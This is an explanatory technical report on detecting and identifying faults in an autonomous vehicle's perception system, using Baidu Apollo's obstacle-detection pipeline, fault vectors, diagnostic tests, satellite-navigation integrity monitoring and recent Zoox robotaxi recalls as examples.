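# Detecting and identifying faults in an autonomous vehicle's perception system while it drives

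## What a perception system does and how it goes wrong

The perception system of an autonomous vehicle is the software that turns sensor data and stored maps into an estimate of the vehicle's surroundings and its own position. The rest of the driving software uses that estimate to plan a path. If the estimate omits a pedestrian, the software plans as though the pedestrian were not there. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, software that checks the perception system while the vehicle drives. A monitor may attempt fault detection (deciding whether anything is wrong) or the harder task of fault identification (deciding what is wrong).

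### From three sensors to one list of obstacles

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) built monitors for obstacle detection in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and tested them on a simulated car. The part of Apollo they monitored has four modules, or processing components, which the rest of this report uses as its running example.

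Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. The car has three sensors that can detect her. Its camera records an image with the detail needed to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but depth has to be estimated from geometry. Its lidar emits laser pulses and calculates distances from the returning light, usually from its travel time, to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Its radar transmits radio waves to measure range, velocity and angle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) compares the sensors' weaknesses: glare and bad weather degrade the camera, fog and rain scatter the lidar's light, and radar works well in darkness and bad weather but can report ghost objects when its signal bounces off reflective surroundings.

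Each sensor feeds its own detector. The camera detector uses a neural network to locate obstacles in the image, then fits a three-dimensional box to each one. The lidar detector runs another neural network on the point cloud. The radar unit detects obstacles itself, and Apollo only converts its output to a common coordinate frame. All three detectors produce a list of obstacles, each with a box, a class such as "car" or "bicycle", a confidence score and sometimes a velocity.

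The fourth module, sensor fusion, matches entries in the three lists that describe the same object and combines them. The pedestrian's three entries become one in the fused list. Apollo's prediction software then estimates where she will go next, the motion planner computes a trajectory that goes around her or stops in front of her, and the control software turns the trajectory into steering and braking.

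Besides detecting obstacles, a perception system estimates the vehicle's own position. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) uses this task as its example, with estimates based on satellite signals, lidar, cameras, motion sensors and a map. As in obstacle detection, several modules make partial estimates, a last module fuses them, and any of these modules can be wrong. For example, satellite positioning becomes unreliable near tall buildings.

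### Modules and outputs

An output is the data that a module produces, such as the camera's obstacle list. Antonante and colleagues treat modules and outputs as separate things and draw the perception system as a directed graph

S = (M ∪ O, E),

where M is the set of modules, O the set of outputs and E the set of arrows between them. An arrow from a module to an output means that the module produces it, and an arrow from an output to a module means that the module uses it. Exactly one module produces each output. The running example therefore has four modules, four outputs and seven arrows: four from the modules to their own lists, and three from the detectors' lists into sensor fusion. The fused list leaves the graph and goes on towards planning.

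Modules and outputs each have failure modes, which are specific ways of being wrong. At any moment a failure mode is either active or inactive, and a module or output is failing if at least one of its failure modes is active. These are the ones in the running example:

| Module | Failure mode of the module | Its output | Failure modes of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-based detector | out-of-distribution sample | lidar obstacles | misdetection, misposition, misclassification |
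| Camera-based detector | out-of-distribution sample | camera obstacles | the same three |
| Radar-based detector | misdetection | radar obstacles | the same three |
| Sensor fusion | misassociation | fused obstacles | the same three |

An out-of-distribution sample is an input unlike the network's training data. A misassociation occurs when sensor fusion pairs entries that belong to different objects. A misdetection is a missing obstacle or a ghost obstacle, a misposition is a position error of more than 2.5 metres in these experiments, and a misclassification is a wrong class. In all, there are sixteen failure modes, four for the modules and twelve for the outputs.

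To write the list, designers must know in advance how their system may fail. Antonante and colleagues expect them to learn this through hazard analysis, and note that a designer can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to any module or output. This keeps the list nominally complete, but it is hard to see how anyone would write a specific check for an unknown failure.

Every module here has exactly one output, but it is still useful to distinguish the two. A monitor can check whether an obstacle list is plausible or fits the other lists, but it can rarely measure whether the algorithm that produced the list is working. The radar is the clearest example, since detection happens inside the sensor unit and Apollo receives only the result. There are exceptions. Some algorithms compute a certificate of their own correctness as they run, and some monitors read the internal values of a neural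 network. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors of the second kind and reports no agreement on which internal layers to read, and results that varied a good deal from one dataset to another.

So whether a module has failed must usually be inferred from its output, and this was true even in the simulator. Antonante and colleagues counted a module's failure mode as active whenever its output had an active failure mode. That seems reasonable for the detectors, but it is less accurate for sensor fusion. If all three detectors miss a pedestrian, the fused list will miss her too, and the rule then counts a misassociation even though the fusion algorithm associated nothing wrongly. Any figure for how well a monitor identifies faulty modules in this system depends on that convention.

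### Broken parts and wrong answers

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different ways a perception system can become dangerous. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware failures and systematic faults such as software bugs. Examples include a camera with dead pixels and a lidar whose timing electronics drop frames. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it.

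That assumption is weak for perception. The second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the remaining risk, which comes from "functional insufficiencies". These occur when the specification is inadequate or when the system, built as specified, does not perform well enough. ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among its examples, and explicitly assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to this standard. The 2022 edition applies to all levels of driving automation.

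The usual example is a neural network shown an unfamiliar image. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained on the Cityscapes dataset, whose fixed set of classes does not include "dog". When a dog crosses the road, the network has no correct label for those pixels. The processor is sound and the code has no bug, so replacing the hardware or restarting the program would not help. Neural networks can also be wrong with high confidence, so an obstacle's confidence score is a poor guide to whether the network has identified it correctly.

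Unfamiliarity also comes in milder forms. The same survey mentions people in winter clothes, when the pedestrian detector was trained on summer images, and a truck lying on its side. But Ferreira and colleagues warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "wrong", because some unfamiliar inputs do no harm and networks also make mistakes on ordinary ones. They would judge a monitor by whether it catches incorrect outputs, which seems right, since these errors reach the planner through the obstacle list.

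The two standards overlap. A lidar can lose detection range because its laser diode has aged or because it is in fog. Possenti and colleagues classify the aged diode as a fault in the strict sense of ISO 26262 and the fog as a matter for ISO 21448, yet both can affect the data in much the same way. ISO lists weather under both standards and accepts that functional insufficiencies could be read as a type of systematic fault, but it keeps the two separate because their remedies differ. An engineer needs this distinction to choose between a new diode and a better algorithm, but a monitor that has only the obstacle lists often cannot make it.

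### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the classical definitions of fault, error and failure, which form a causal chain and are more precise than everyday usage. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before an input activates it, and many errors never reach the outside of the system.

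Suppose the camera-based detector in the running example has the same blind spot for dogs. The fault is the gap in its training, which stays dormant until a dog appears. The dog then triggers an error inside the network, in the form of wrong intermediate values. When the detector outputs a list that omits the dog, it has failed. That failure is an external fault for sensor fusion, which receives the list, so the chain of fault, error and failure starts again there.

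If the camera detector misses the dog but the radar lists it and sensor fusion keeps the entry, the fused list is correct and the planner receives what it needs. This redundancy is the main reason for carrying three sensors. But Possenti and colleagues point out that masking a degraded sensor through fusion does not identify it. A car could drive for some time with a failing camera detector and no sign of the failure in the fused list. If the radar then had no view of a dog, the fused list could omit it.

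Researchers who study perception monitoring mostly drop the three-way distinction. Antonante and colleagues use "fault" and "failure" interchangeably and include failures of the intended function. Possenti and colleagues extend "fault" to cover fog and rain. From here on, this report also uses "fault" broadly, to mean any condition in which a module or output is wrong, including when software runs correctly but gives a wrong answer. Used this way, the word no longer separates cause from effect. Strictly, a pedestrian missing from the camera list is a failure of the detector, and a fault only from the standpoint of sensor fusion. This matters little for a monitor that reads outputs, because it observes the wrong output, and engineers can look for the cause afterwards.

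### Testing before release, and what a monitor lacks

Manufacturers try to remove faults before a vehicle reaches the road, which would be better than detecting them while it drives. Antonante and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that the industry offers for safety, and find a gap in each. The first is driving until the crash rate per mile is demonstrably lower than that of human drivers. A statistically significant result would take billions of miles in representative conditions, and in principle the count starts again with every software update. The second is simulation, which makes it easier to accumulate miles, but nobody has built a realistic enough simulator, and doing so may in some respects be harder than building the self-driving car. The third is listing the scenarios that a vehicle could meet and testing each one, which leaves any unlisted scenario untested. The fourth is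 counting disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver has to take over. A falling count shows that the vehicle is improving, but doesn't establish that it is safe.

Better tests could answer some of these objections to testing as proof of safety, but even a thorough test programme yields only a rate, such as the number of missed pedestrians per million miles. It cannot establish whether the camera detector is missing a pedestrian now, and the vehicle needs that information in order to brake. The vehicle also changes after release, as laser diodes and photodetectors age and vibration and heat shift the alignment between sensors.

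A monitor does not replace testing, because it is also software that has to be tested. Results so far are mixed. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which several published monitoring methods performed unsatisfactorily, although the original papers had reported good results. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one monitor that looks for inconsistencies between perception models and another that looks for scenes outside the training data. Both worked in a first evaluation, but it was qualitative and did not include the automatic switch to a fallback system.

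Unlike a monitor, a test can use ground truth, a reliable record of what was actually there. In the Apollo experiments, the simulator supplied this record, so Antonante and colleagues could compare each obstacle list with the true positions and classes of everything on the simulated road and label every failure mode as active or inactive. No such record exists while a vehicle is driving on a real road. If the vehicle had a trustworthy list of obstacles, it could use that list to drive and would not need to check its own. A monitor has to rely on indirect evidence: whether the outputs agree with one another, whether they agree with the outputs from a moment earlier, and whether they are physically plausible.

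In one simulated run, a monitor that compares lists of detected objects misses a fault when two detectors make the same mistake. A deer crosses the road ahead of the car. The radar detects it but the camera-based detector does not, so their lists disagree and the monitor raises an alarm. As the car gets closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's, but the lidar-based detector misses it too. For a few metres, the camera and lidar lists match because neither includes the deer, and the alarm stops. The alarm resumes when the deer comes back into the radar's view.

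## Fault detection and fault identification defined

The alarm in the deer run showed that two obstacle lists disagreed, but not whether the camera-based detector had missed a deer or the radar had reported an obstacle that wasn't there. Antonante and colleagues define detection and identification using a single string of zeros and ones.

### The fault vector

Put the failure modes in a fixed order and number them from 1 to N, where N is 16 in the running example. At any moment, let f_i equal 1 if failure mode i is active and 0 if it is inactive. The fault vector is then

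f = (f_1, f_2, ..., f_16), where each f_i is 0 or 1.

Suppose the camera list omits the pedestrian and every other list is right. The entry of f for a misdetection in the camera list is then 1. The entry for the camera-based detector is also 1, because a module counts as failed whenever its output fails. The other fourteen entries are 0. The car can't measure f directly, so a monitor has to estimate it.

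Fault detection means deciding whether f contains at least one 1. Fault identification means deciding exactly which entries are 1.

A monitor that correctly identifies the active failure modes also detects faults, because a fault is present whenever its output vector contains a 1. Detecting a fault, however, is not enough to identify it. Detection has two possible outputs, while identification has 2^16 = 65,536, one for each possible vector. Only the vector of all zeros means that no listed failure mode is active, so a correct alarm rules out that vector and leaves 65,535.

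Many of those are implausible. If a wrong output always implies a failing module, each module and its output can be in only 9 of their 16 combinations, which leaves 9^4 = 6,561 vectors. If a designer instead assumes that at most two failure modes are ever active, only 137 vectors remain. But the deer run violates that assumption because the camera and lidar lists both omitted the deer for a few metres. That makes at least four active entries, one for each list and one for each detector.

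Identification can also be partly right. If the camera missed the pedestrian but the monitor attributes the fault to the lidar, the monitor has correctly raised an alarm but misidentified the fault. If one failure mode is active and the monitor's estimate is all zeros, fifteen of its sixteen entries are correct, yet it has missed the fault. A monitor can therefore score high per entry and still be very poor at detecting faults.

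Even a perfect estimate of f does not single out the pedestrian, because the vector has an entry for each failure mode and none for individual obstacles. Because "misdetection" covers both missing obstacles and ghosts, a 1 in that entry could mean that a real person is missing from the planner's input or that the planner will brake for an obstacle that does not exist. A designer could split this failure mode in two for each of the four lists, which would give the vector twenty entries and 1,048,576 possible values.

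### Isolation, identification and exclusion

Control engineers use "identification" differently. Isermann and Ballé published the usual definitions in 1997, and the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) lists them on its page *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*. "Isolation" means finding the kind and location of a fault. "Identification" comes afterwards and means finding the fault's size and how it changes over time. "Diagnosis" covers both.

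Identification, as Antonante and colleagues use the term, is therefore closest to isolation. A failure mode gives the location of a fault (the camera list) and its kind (a misposition), but not its size. A pedestrian reported 3 metres from her true position produces the same fault vector as one reported 30 metres off. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), a manual for control engineers, also treats detection as a choice between f = 0 and f ≠ 0, but its f is an input signal that can have a magnitude, which identification in the older sense would estimate. The magnitude would be useful in a car too, but a monitor that knew the size and direction of a position error could correct the list, and that is difficult without ground truth. Below, "identification" keeps the meaning that Antonante and colleagues give it.

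A satellite navigation receiver can sometimes detect a fault without being able to identify its source. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, the receiver uses redundant measurements to check its own position. It needs distance measurements from four satellites to solve for its position and clock error. According to an analysis in the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a fifth satellite may allow the receiver to detect a large error, but it needs a sixth to identify the satellite responsible.

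Four satellite measurements will generally fit some position exactly, even if one of them is wrong. If five measurements disagree, removing any one of them leaves four that fit, so any of the five satellites could be faulty. With six, only removing the faulty satellite leaves five that agree. The satellites' positions in the sky also matter, so six are not always enough to identify the fault.

The same analysis estimated how often each function would be available to an aircraft using only GPS on a nonprecision approach. With 21 working satellites and the US government still deliberately degrading civilian signals, detection was available 71% of the time on average and identification 38%. With 24 satellites and no deliberate degradation, these averages rose to 100% and 96% for a single-frequency receiver. Identification needed more redundancy in both cases, and its availability improved more.

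Many satellite navigation receivers also exclude faults after detecting them, which is called "fault detection and exclusion". *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) uses "exclusion" to mean choosing to compute a position from a subset of the measurements, and notes that other engineers have called this isolation, identification or reconfiguration. After detecting a fault, the receiver leaves out one candidate set of measurements at a time and tests whether the rest agree. If none of the remaining sets passes, the receiver interrupts the mission. If several pass, it may use any of them.

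That last step separates exclusion from identification. The receiver needs measurements it can keep using, and it can get them without identifying which satellite failed. It might discard a sound satellite along with the faulty one and still compute a good position. It might also discard only the sound one. Exclusion makes interruptions rarer, but Joerger and Pervan count such wrong exclusions as part of the added risk of a dangerously wrong position that nobody notices. In a car, exclusion would mean dropping the camera list and fusing only the other two. Antonante and colleagues don't go as far as exclusion, since they leave the response to a fault to whoever designs the vehicle.

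### Wrong outputs and the modules behind them

In the running example, twelve entries of the fault vector describe outputs and four describe modules. Antonante and colleagues expect the output entries to be more useful while the car is driving, because the car can then avoid relying on unreliable outputs. They expect designers and regulators to usually learn more from knowing which module failed.

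A ghost object in the lidar list illustrates the difference. The rest of the drive software can use the fact that the list contains a misdetection without knowing the cause. An engineer would want to know whether an object was unfamiliar to the neural network or something else had gone wrong, such as stray reflections in the point cloud. Several causes can produce the same wrong output, and the fault vector can record only those that someone has listed.

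In the Apollo experiments, the module entries add little information. None of the tests examined a module directly, so module faults were inferred from the rule that a wrong output implies a failing module. Antonante and colleagues mention that a designer might also add the converse rule, that a module with an active out-of-distribution failure mode produces a wrong output. If both rules held for every module, the twelve output entries would determine the four module entries, and module identification would add no information.

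A test is more informative when it checks a module directly. Another example is a system that estimates a car's motion by aligning successive lidar scans. One module extracts distinctive points from each scan, and a second aligns them. If the second module uses an algorithm that certifies its own solutions, a test can use the certificate to check whether the alignment was the best available. If the estimated motion is physically impossible but the certificate is sound, the alignment module has worked correctly, and the points it received are the suspected cause.

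### Fusion that faithfully combines bad inputs

Suppose the camera and lidar lists both place a parked van 4 metres too far to the left, and the radar has no view of it. Sensor fusion correctly matches the two entries and gives the van the same wrong position. The fused list is wrong by definition because its position error exceeds 2.5 metres, but is the fusion module faulty?

Under the rule in the experiments, fusion counts as faulty here, as it did when all three detectors missed the pedestrian. Antonante and colleagues depart from that rule in a worked example about the limits of identification, where they assume that fusion need not fail when its inputs are wrong. That assumption seems better for finding a cause. *Finding faults* (2021), a review of fault diagnosis in industrial systems, explains that symptoms often include secondary misbehaviour, which results from the primary fault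 and is not the root cause. The misplaced van in the fused list is secondary in this sense.

To decide whether fusion failed, an engineer needs a specification of how many bad inputs, and of what kinds, it should withstand. Judging an output against the world and a module against its inputs is enough for the van only because both inputs were wrong in the same way. If the lidar had placed the van correctly and fusion had still adopted the camera's position, the camera's list would have been bad, but fusion is meant to cope with one bad list.

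The same difficulty appears one step earlier. If fog thins out the lidar's point cloud and the detector misses the van, the detector may have done as well as any algorithm could with those points. The sensor would be the obvious place to look for the fault, but the running example's graph contains only a lidar-based detector, not the lidar sensor itself, so the detector's entry becomes 1. Which module is identified as faulty therefore depends on which modules the designers included in the graph.

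### An error just under the tolerance

A failure mode is active if the camera list places a pedestrian 2.6 metres from where she is standing, but not if the error is 2.4 metres. The smaller error is still large enough for the list to show her on the pavement when she is in the road.

If each f_i has to be 0 or 1, some threshold is unavoidable, and a fixed one has a practical advantage. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) uses a threshold to define a satellite fault so that different countries can count faults and get the same number. A satellite is in a fault state when its ranging error, for the worst-placed user, exceeds a set multiple of its stated accuracy. Walter and colleagues rejected a statistical definition because an observer could not always tell whether a fault had occurred without examining the surrounding data. Their threshold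 also adjusts to each satellite's stated accuracy. The 2.5-metre threshold in the Apollo experiments is harder to defend because it is the same for a pedestrian 5 metres ahead and a lorry 80 metres away.

Without ground truth, a monitor cannot apply even that fixed line exactly. Antonante and colleagues use 2.5 metres twice: as the limit on an output's error against ground truth, and as the limit on the distance between the positions that two outputs give for the same obstacle. The limits are not equivalent:

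| Camera error | Lidar error | Active mispositions | Distance between the two | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m left | 2.4 m right | none | 4.8 m | FAIL |
| 2.6 m left | 0.2 m left | camera | 2.4 m | PASS |
| 3 m left | 3 m left | both | 0 m | PASS |

Two outputs that are both within tolerance can be up to 5 metres apart, so only a disagreement of more than 5 metres proves that at least one of them is at fault. Raising the test's limit to 5 metres would remove false alarms like the one in the first row, but the test would miss many more single faults. In practice, the region "just under the tolerance" is several metres wide, and within it the test result and the fault vector can differ even if the software works as designed.

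### A fault that no manoeuvre depends on

Antonante and colleagues observe that misplacing a car on the far side of a divided highway matters less than missing a pedestrian in front of the vehicle. Each fault still counts as a 1 in the fault vector, because the definitions depend only on whether an output is correct.

Counting only the faults that bear on the vehicle's current plan is difficult because the planner makes that plan from the obstacle list, which may itself be wrong. If a motorcycle is missing from the list when the car is about to move into its lane, no step of the plan refers to the motorcycle. To decide whether the omission matters, a monitor would have to compare the plan with the one the car would have made from a correct list, and a monitor on the road has no correct list. Relevance can also change in a second or two, when a car that was going straight starts to turn.

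Antonante and colleagues use a cruder filter for relevance. Their tests compare only obstacles that both sensors could see and that lie within 5 metres of a drivable lane. If the system reports a nonexistent obstacle in a field 30 metres from the road, the obstacle list is still wrong, but the tests will not detect the error. The filter depends on the map and the sensors' fields of view, so a mistake in the obstacle list cannot disable it.

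Aviation treats correctness and consequence separately. Walter and colleagues define a satellite fault without reference to what any particular aircraft is doing. But the RAIM detection requirement, as the National Research Council gives it, depends on the phase of flight. The receiver must detect, with a probability of at least 0.999, a malfunction that pushes the position error beyond 2 nautical miles en route or 0.3 nautical miles on a nonprecision approach, so the same malfunction may require an alarm on approach but not en route. The fault vector resembles the satellite definition. It seems sensible to keep severity out of it and in the rules for responding to a fault, because an engineer counting the camera's mistakes would want to include the harmless ones.

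### Failure modes that nobody listed

The running example shows how easily a list of failure modes can be incomplete. Obstacles in Apollo can include a velocity. Suppose the radar list gives a cyclist's correct position and class, but lists her as stationary when she is riding at 6 metres per second towards the car's path. No obstacle is missing, misplaced or misclassified, so all the radar list's entries in f are 0, but the planner may still pull the car out in front of her.

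Without further entries, f = 0 means only that no listed failure mode is active, so something else could still be wrong. Antonante and colleagues rely on the generic "unknown failure mode" to cover such cases, and by definition it does. If the radar list has an entry for "wrong in some other way", the cyclist's false velocity sets that entry to 1, and f = 0 again means that nothing is wrong.

But the tests in the experiments would give a monitor little help in finding out that the entry is 1. Some tests compare two lists from the same moment, but they check the number, position and class of obstacles, which are all correct. Other tests compare lists from consecutive moments, using each obstacle's velocity to predict its new position. The interval is usually less than 30 milliseconds, in which a cyclist at 6 metres per second covers less than 18 centimetres. The threshold is 2.5 metres, so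 the velocity would have to be wrong by more than 80 metres per second to trigger the test.

Even when a test responds, it may not identify the fault. Suppose that the camera list disagrees with all the others. If every test that can respond to a camera misdetection can equally respond to the camera's unknown failure mode, the results cannot distinguish the two. A monitor that learns from labelled examples has the same problem, because it would need examples of the unknown failure, and a failure that engineers can collect and label is already a known failure mode.

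The unknown mode is still worth including. If the camera list disagrees with the others, it may be correct and useful to report that the camera list is wrong in some unspecified way. Without the unknown mode, the monitor could be forced to name a specific but incorrect failure mode. The unknown mode can therefore let the monitor report where a fault is without saying what kind it is. It doesn't help with a failure that no test responds to, which is the kind a designer is most likely to have left off the list of failure modes.

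### A missing capability and the Zoox smoke recall

A perception system may also lack a function altogether, so that there is no module to fail or output to be wrong. A July 2026 recall by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, comes close to this.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes an unoccupied robotaxi that encountered heavy smoke on June 20. The smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had cordoned off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote Zoox employee, and first responders put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events. It recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles and released an update on July 15.

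The public documents do not identify the faulty component more narrowly than the driving software as a whole. Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, and the only component it named was the "automated driving system (ADS) software". It left the field for the cause blank, as it had in the first version, sent to NHTSA on July 8. In its acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), NHTSA filed the recall under self-driving software and emphasized detection, saying that the software may fail to detect smoke and so allow the vehicle to enter an area of low visibility. Zoox may still have had an explanation, since it investigated the root cause and discussed it with NHTSA.

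Several explanations fit these facts, and they would produce different fault vectors. If the smoke hid a fire engine or a hose from the detectors, the obstacle lists had ordinary misdetections. If Zoox's software includes a module that estimates smoke or visibility, that module may have reported the smoke late or not at all. The hard braking suggests that the vehicle eventually detected something. Detection may therefore have been adequate and the planner slow to respond, which would put the fault outside the perception system.

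Alternatively, perhaps no part of the software was responsible for recognising smoke of this kind, as would certainly be true in the running example. Smoke is not an obstacle with a box and a class, so a list that omits it could be correct by every test, and all sixteen entries of f could be 0 while the car drove into a cloud it could not see through. Every module would have done what its designers specified, and the fault would lie in the specification, which ISO 21448 covers.

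It matters here whether Zoox's software already had some ability to detect smoke. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* describes the update as adding smoke-detection capabilities, but Zoox says the update "enhances existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke". If Zoox is right, an existing function performed too weakly, and its designers could have given it a failure mode. A function that is missing entirely isn't in the graph, so designers can't give it a failure mode. They can only attach one such as "did not report poor visibility" to the final output, which requires thinking of the missing function first, or use the unknown failure mode. Either would at best locate the fault in the perception system's final output, which is hardly more specific than "ADS software".

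An earlier Zoox recall fits the definitions much more easily. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox described a vehicle that is stationary, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, with a person lying on the ground beside it. In rare cases, the vehicle could start to drive away without continuing to detect the person. This is a misdetection in an obstacle list, although Zoox did not specify which module lost track of the person. Engineers who know about the fault can also write a test that checks whether a person who was lying beside a stationary car a moment ago is still in the list.

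## What monitoring the whole pipeline adds to monitoring each module

Checking that a person lying beside a stationary car stays in the obstacle list requires only that list and its recent history. Most published perception monitors are similarly narrow. They watch one module, usually a neural network, and ignore the outputs of the others. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys such monitors and ends by calling for an approach that also considers the whole robotic system and how its modules interact over time. Antonante and colleagues propose such an approach for perception, and it can include the narrow monitors as components.

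### Monitors for a single module

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that run alongside a neural network without changing it. It groups the monitors by whether they read the network's inputs, internal values or outputs.

An input monitor judges an image or a point cloud without examining how the detector processes it. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If the autoencoder reconstructs an image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the monitor raises an alarm. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the autoencoder might fail on an image that the detector might still process correctly. Other monitors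 avoid this problem by checking the detector's internal values. One method stores the range of values that each neuron took during training and raises an alarm when a neuron's value falls outside its range.

Output monitors often use an uncertainty threshold. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off. If the network labels an obstacle a pedestrian in one run and a cyclist in the next, it is uncertain. The monitor raises an alarm when the variation between runs exceeds the threshold. Other output monitors apply plausibility rules. Antonante and colleagues cite a rule that if the network labels an object a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it should still do so in the next five frames with a probability above 0.6.

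Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. They write that input monitors handle subtle problems poorly, internal monitors often need a lot of computing power, and output monitors are less useful when a network produces wrong outputs with high confidence.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) gives a recent measure of how hard the task is. Its monitor is designed to detect when CenterPoint, a lidar-based detector, misses objects. It reads the detector's internal layers and reduces each channel of a layer to five statistics (the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles). A small separate network uses these statistics from several successive frames to estimate the probability that the detector is missing something in the current frame. For training and testing, a frame counted as an error if at least one road user in a corridor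 reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side had no matching detection within 3 metres.

On recorded drives from the public NuScenes dataset, the best version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.704. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a random frame with a miss higher than a random frame without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A matching monitor that used only the current frame reached 0.686. The detector's own confidence reached 0.436, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame.

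To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also had to raise an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one. The test set had 918 error frames out of 6,019, so the monitor would raise roughly 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones. About 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with the 15% of all frames that contain a miss. Even a correct alarm does not locate the missed object or show whether it is absent from the list or badly misplaced. Yatbaz and colleagues offer TRIM as a supplementary signal that needs little computation, and do not claim that it could assure safety by itself.

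### What these monitors miss

Suppose each detector in the running example had its own monitor. When the pedestrian steps out from behind the truck, the lidar-based detector lists her and the camera-based detector does not. Neither monitor can use this disagreement, because neither receives the other detector's list. Antonante and colleagues' main argument for system-level monitoring, made in 2020, was that it can cross-check results between modules, which a monitor confined to one module cannot do. Yatbaz and colleagues reasonably object that extra sensors installed purely for monitoring are not always worth the cost, but a car that already uses a camera, a lidar and a radar for driving can cross-check their results without adding any.

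Errors can also arise after the detectors have finished. Suppose all three list both the truck and the pedestrian correctly, but sensor fusion matches her entries to the truck's and outputs a single obstacle. The detectors' outputs are correct, so their monitors should not raise an alarm, yet the pedestrian is missing from the list the planner reads. A plausibility rule for the fused list might not help either, because a street with a parked truck and no pedestrian is plausible. Comparing the fused list with the lidar list would reveal the loss.

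An uncertainty threshold cannot catch confident mistakes. When a network misses a pedestrian, it may not even produce a candidate box, in which case there is no confidence score to compare with the threshold. A second sensor can expose such mistakes however confident the first network was, provided that the second sensor's detector doesn't make the same mistake.

### The three obstacle tests

The basic unit of a system-level monitor is the diagnostic test, a check that returns PASS or FAIL. Its scope is the set of failure modes on which it bears. Antonante and colleagues write a test as a function of the entries of the fault vector f in its scope:

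z = t(f_scope), where z is 0 for PASS and 1 for FAIL.

This function describes how the test responds to faults. The software that runs the test has no access to f and computes z from the obstacle lists.

In the Apollo experiments, each test compares two lists, A and B, from as nearly the same moment as possible. The software first discards every obstacle outside a region Ω, which is the area that both sensors cover and that lies within 5 metres of a drivable lane. This leaves the shorter lists A_Ω and B_Ω. The misdetection test then counts them:

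FAIL if |A_Ω| ≠ |B_Ω|, otherwise PASS.

For the other two tests, the software pairs obstacles from the two lists so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Let C be the set of pairs (l, r). The misposition test is

FAIL if some pair in C has |pos(l) − pos(r)| ≥ 2.5 metres, otherwise PASS,

and the misclassification test is

FAIL if some pair in C has cls(l) ≠ cls(r), otherwise PASS,

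where pos is an obstacle's position and cls its class. Apollo's four lists make six pairs, and each pair gets all three tests. That gives eighteen tests, which Antonante and colleagues ran every 0.3 seconds.

The misdetection test only compares the number of obstacles in each list, so a missed obstacle and a false one can cancel out. Suppose the lidar list correctly contains the truck and the pedestrian, while the camera list contains the truck and a nonexistent bicycle 6 metres beyond the pedestrian. Both lists have two obstacles, so the misdetection test passes. The software pairs the pedestrian with the bicycle because neither has a better match, and the other two tests fail. These failures are evidence of a fault, but they suggest that one obstacle has the wrong position and class, when the camera list actually omits the pedestrian and includes a bicycle that isn't there.

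The accuracy figures from the experiments would not show this confusion. Antonante and colleagues labeled the failure modes by comparing each list with the simulator's ground truth, using the same three tests. The ground truth also contains two obstacles here, so the camera list would not get a misdetection label.

### How far to trust a test

An ideal test would fail whenever at least one failure mode in its scope is active, and pass otherwise. A comparison cannot achieve this, because two wrong lists may agree. Antonante and colleagues therefore define weaker kinds of test as well:

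| Kind of test | No failure mode in scope active | Some active, but not all | All active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic OR | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| Deterministic Weak-OR | PASS | FAIL | PASS or FAIL |
| Deterministic Weaker-OR | PASS | PASS or FAIL | PASS or FAIL |

(The printed formula for the Weak-OR has PASS and FAIL the wrong way round in the first two cases. The table follows the explanation beneath it.)

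All three kinds always pass when nothing is wrong, but the real tests can raise false alarms, since two positions that are each within tolerance can still be more than 2.5 metres apart. Antonante and colleagues account for false alarms with a probabilistic model called the Noisy-OR. Each failure mode i in the test's scope triggers the test with probability p_d,i when active and causes a false alarm with probability p_a,i when inactive. The probability of a PASS is the product, over the scope, of 1 − p_d,i for each active failure mode and 1 − p_a,i for each inactive one.

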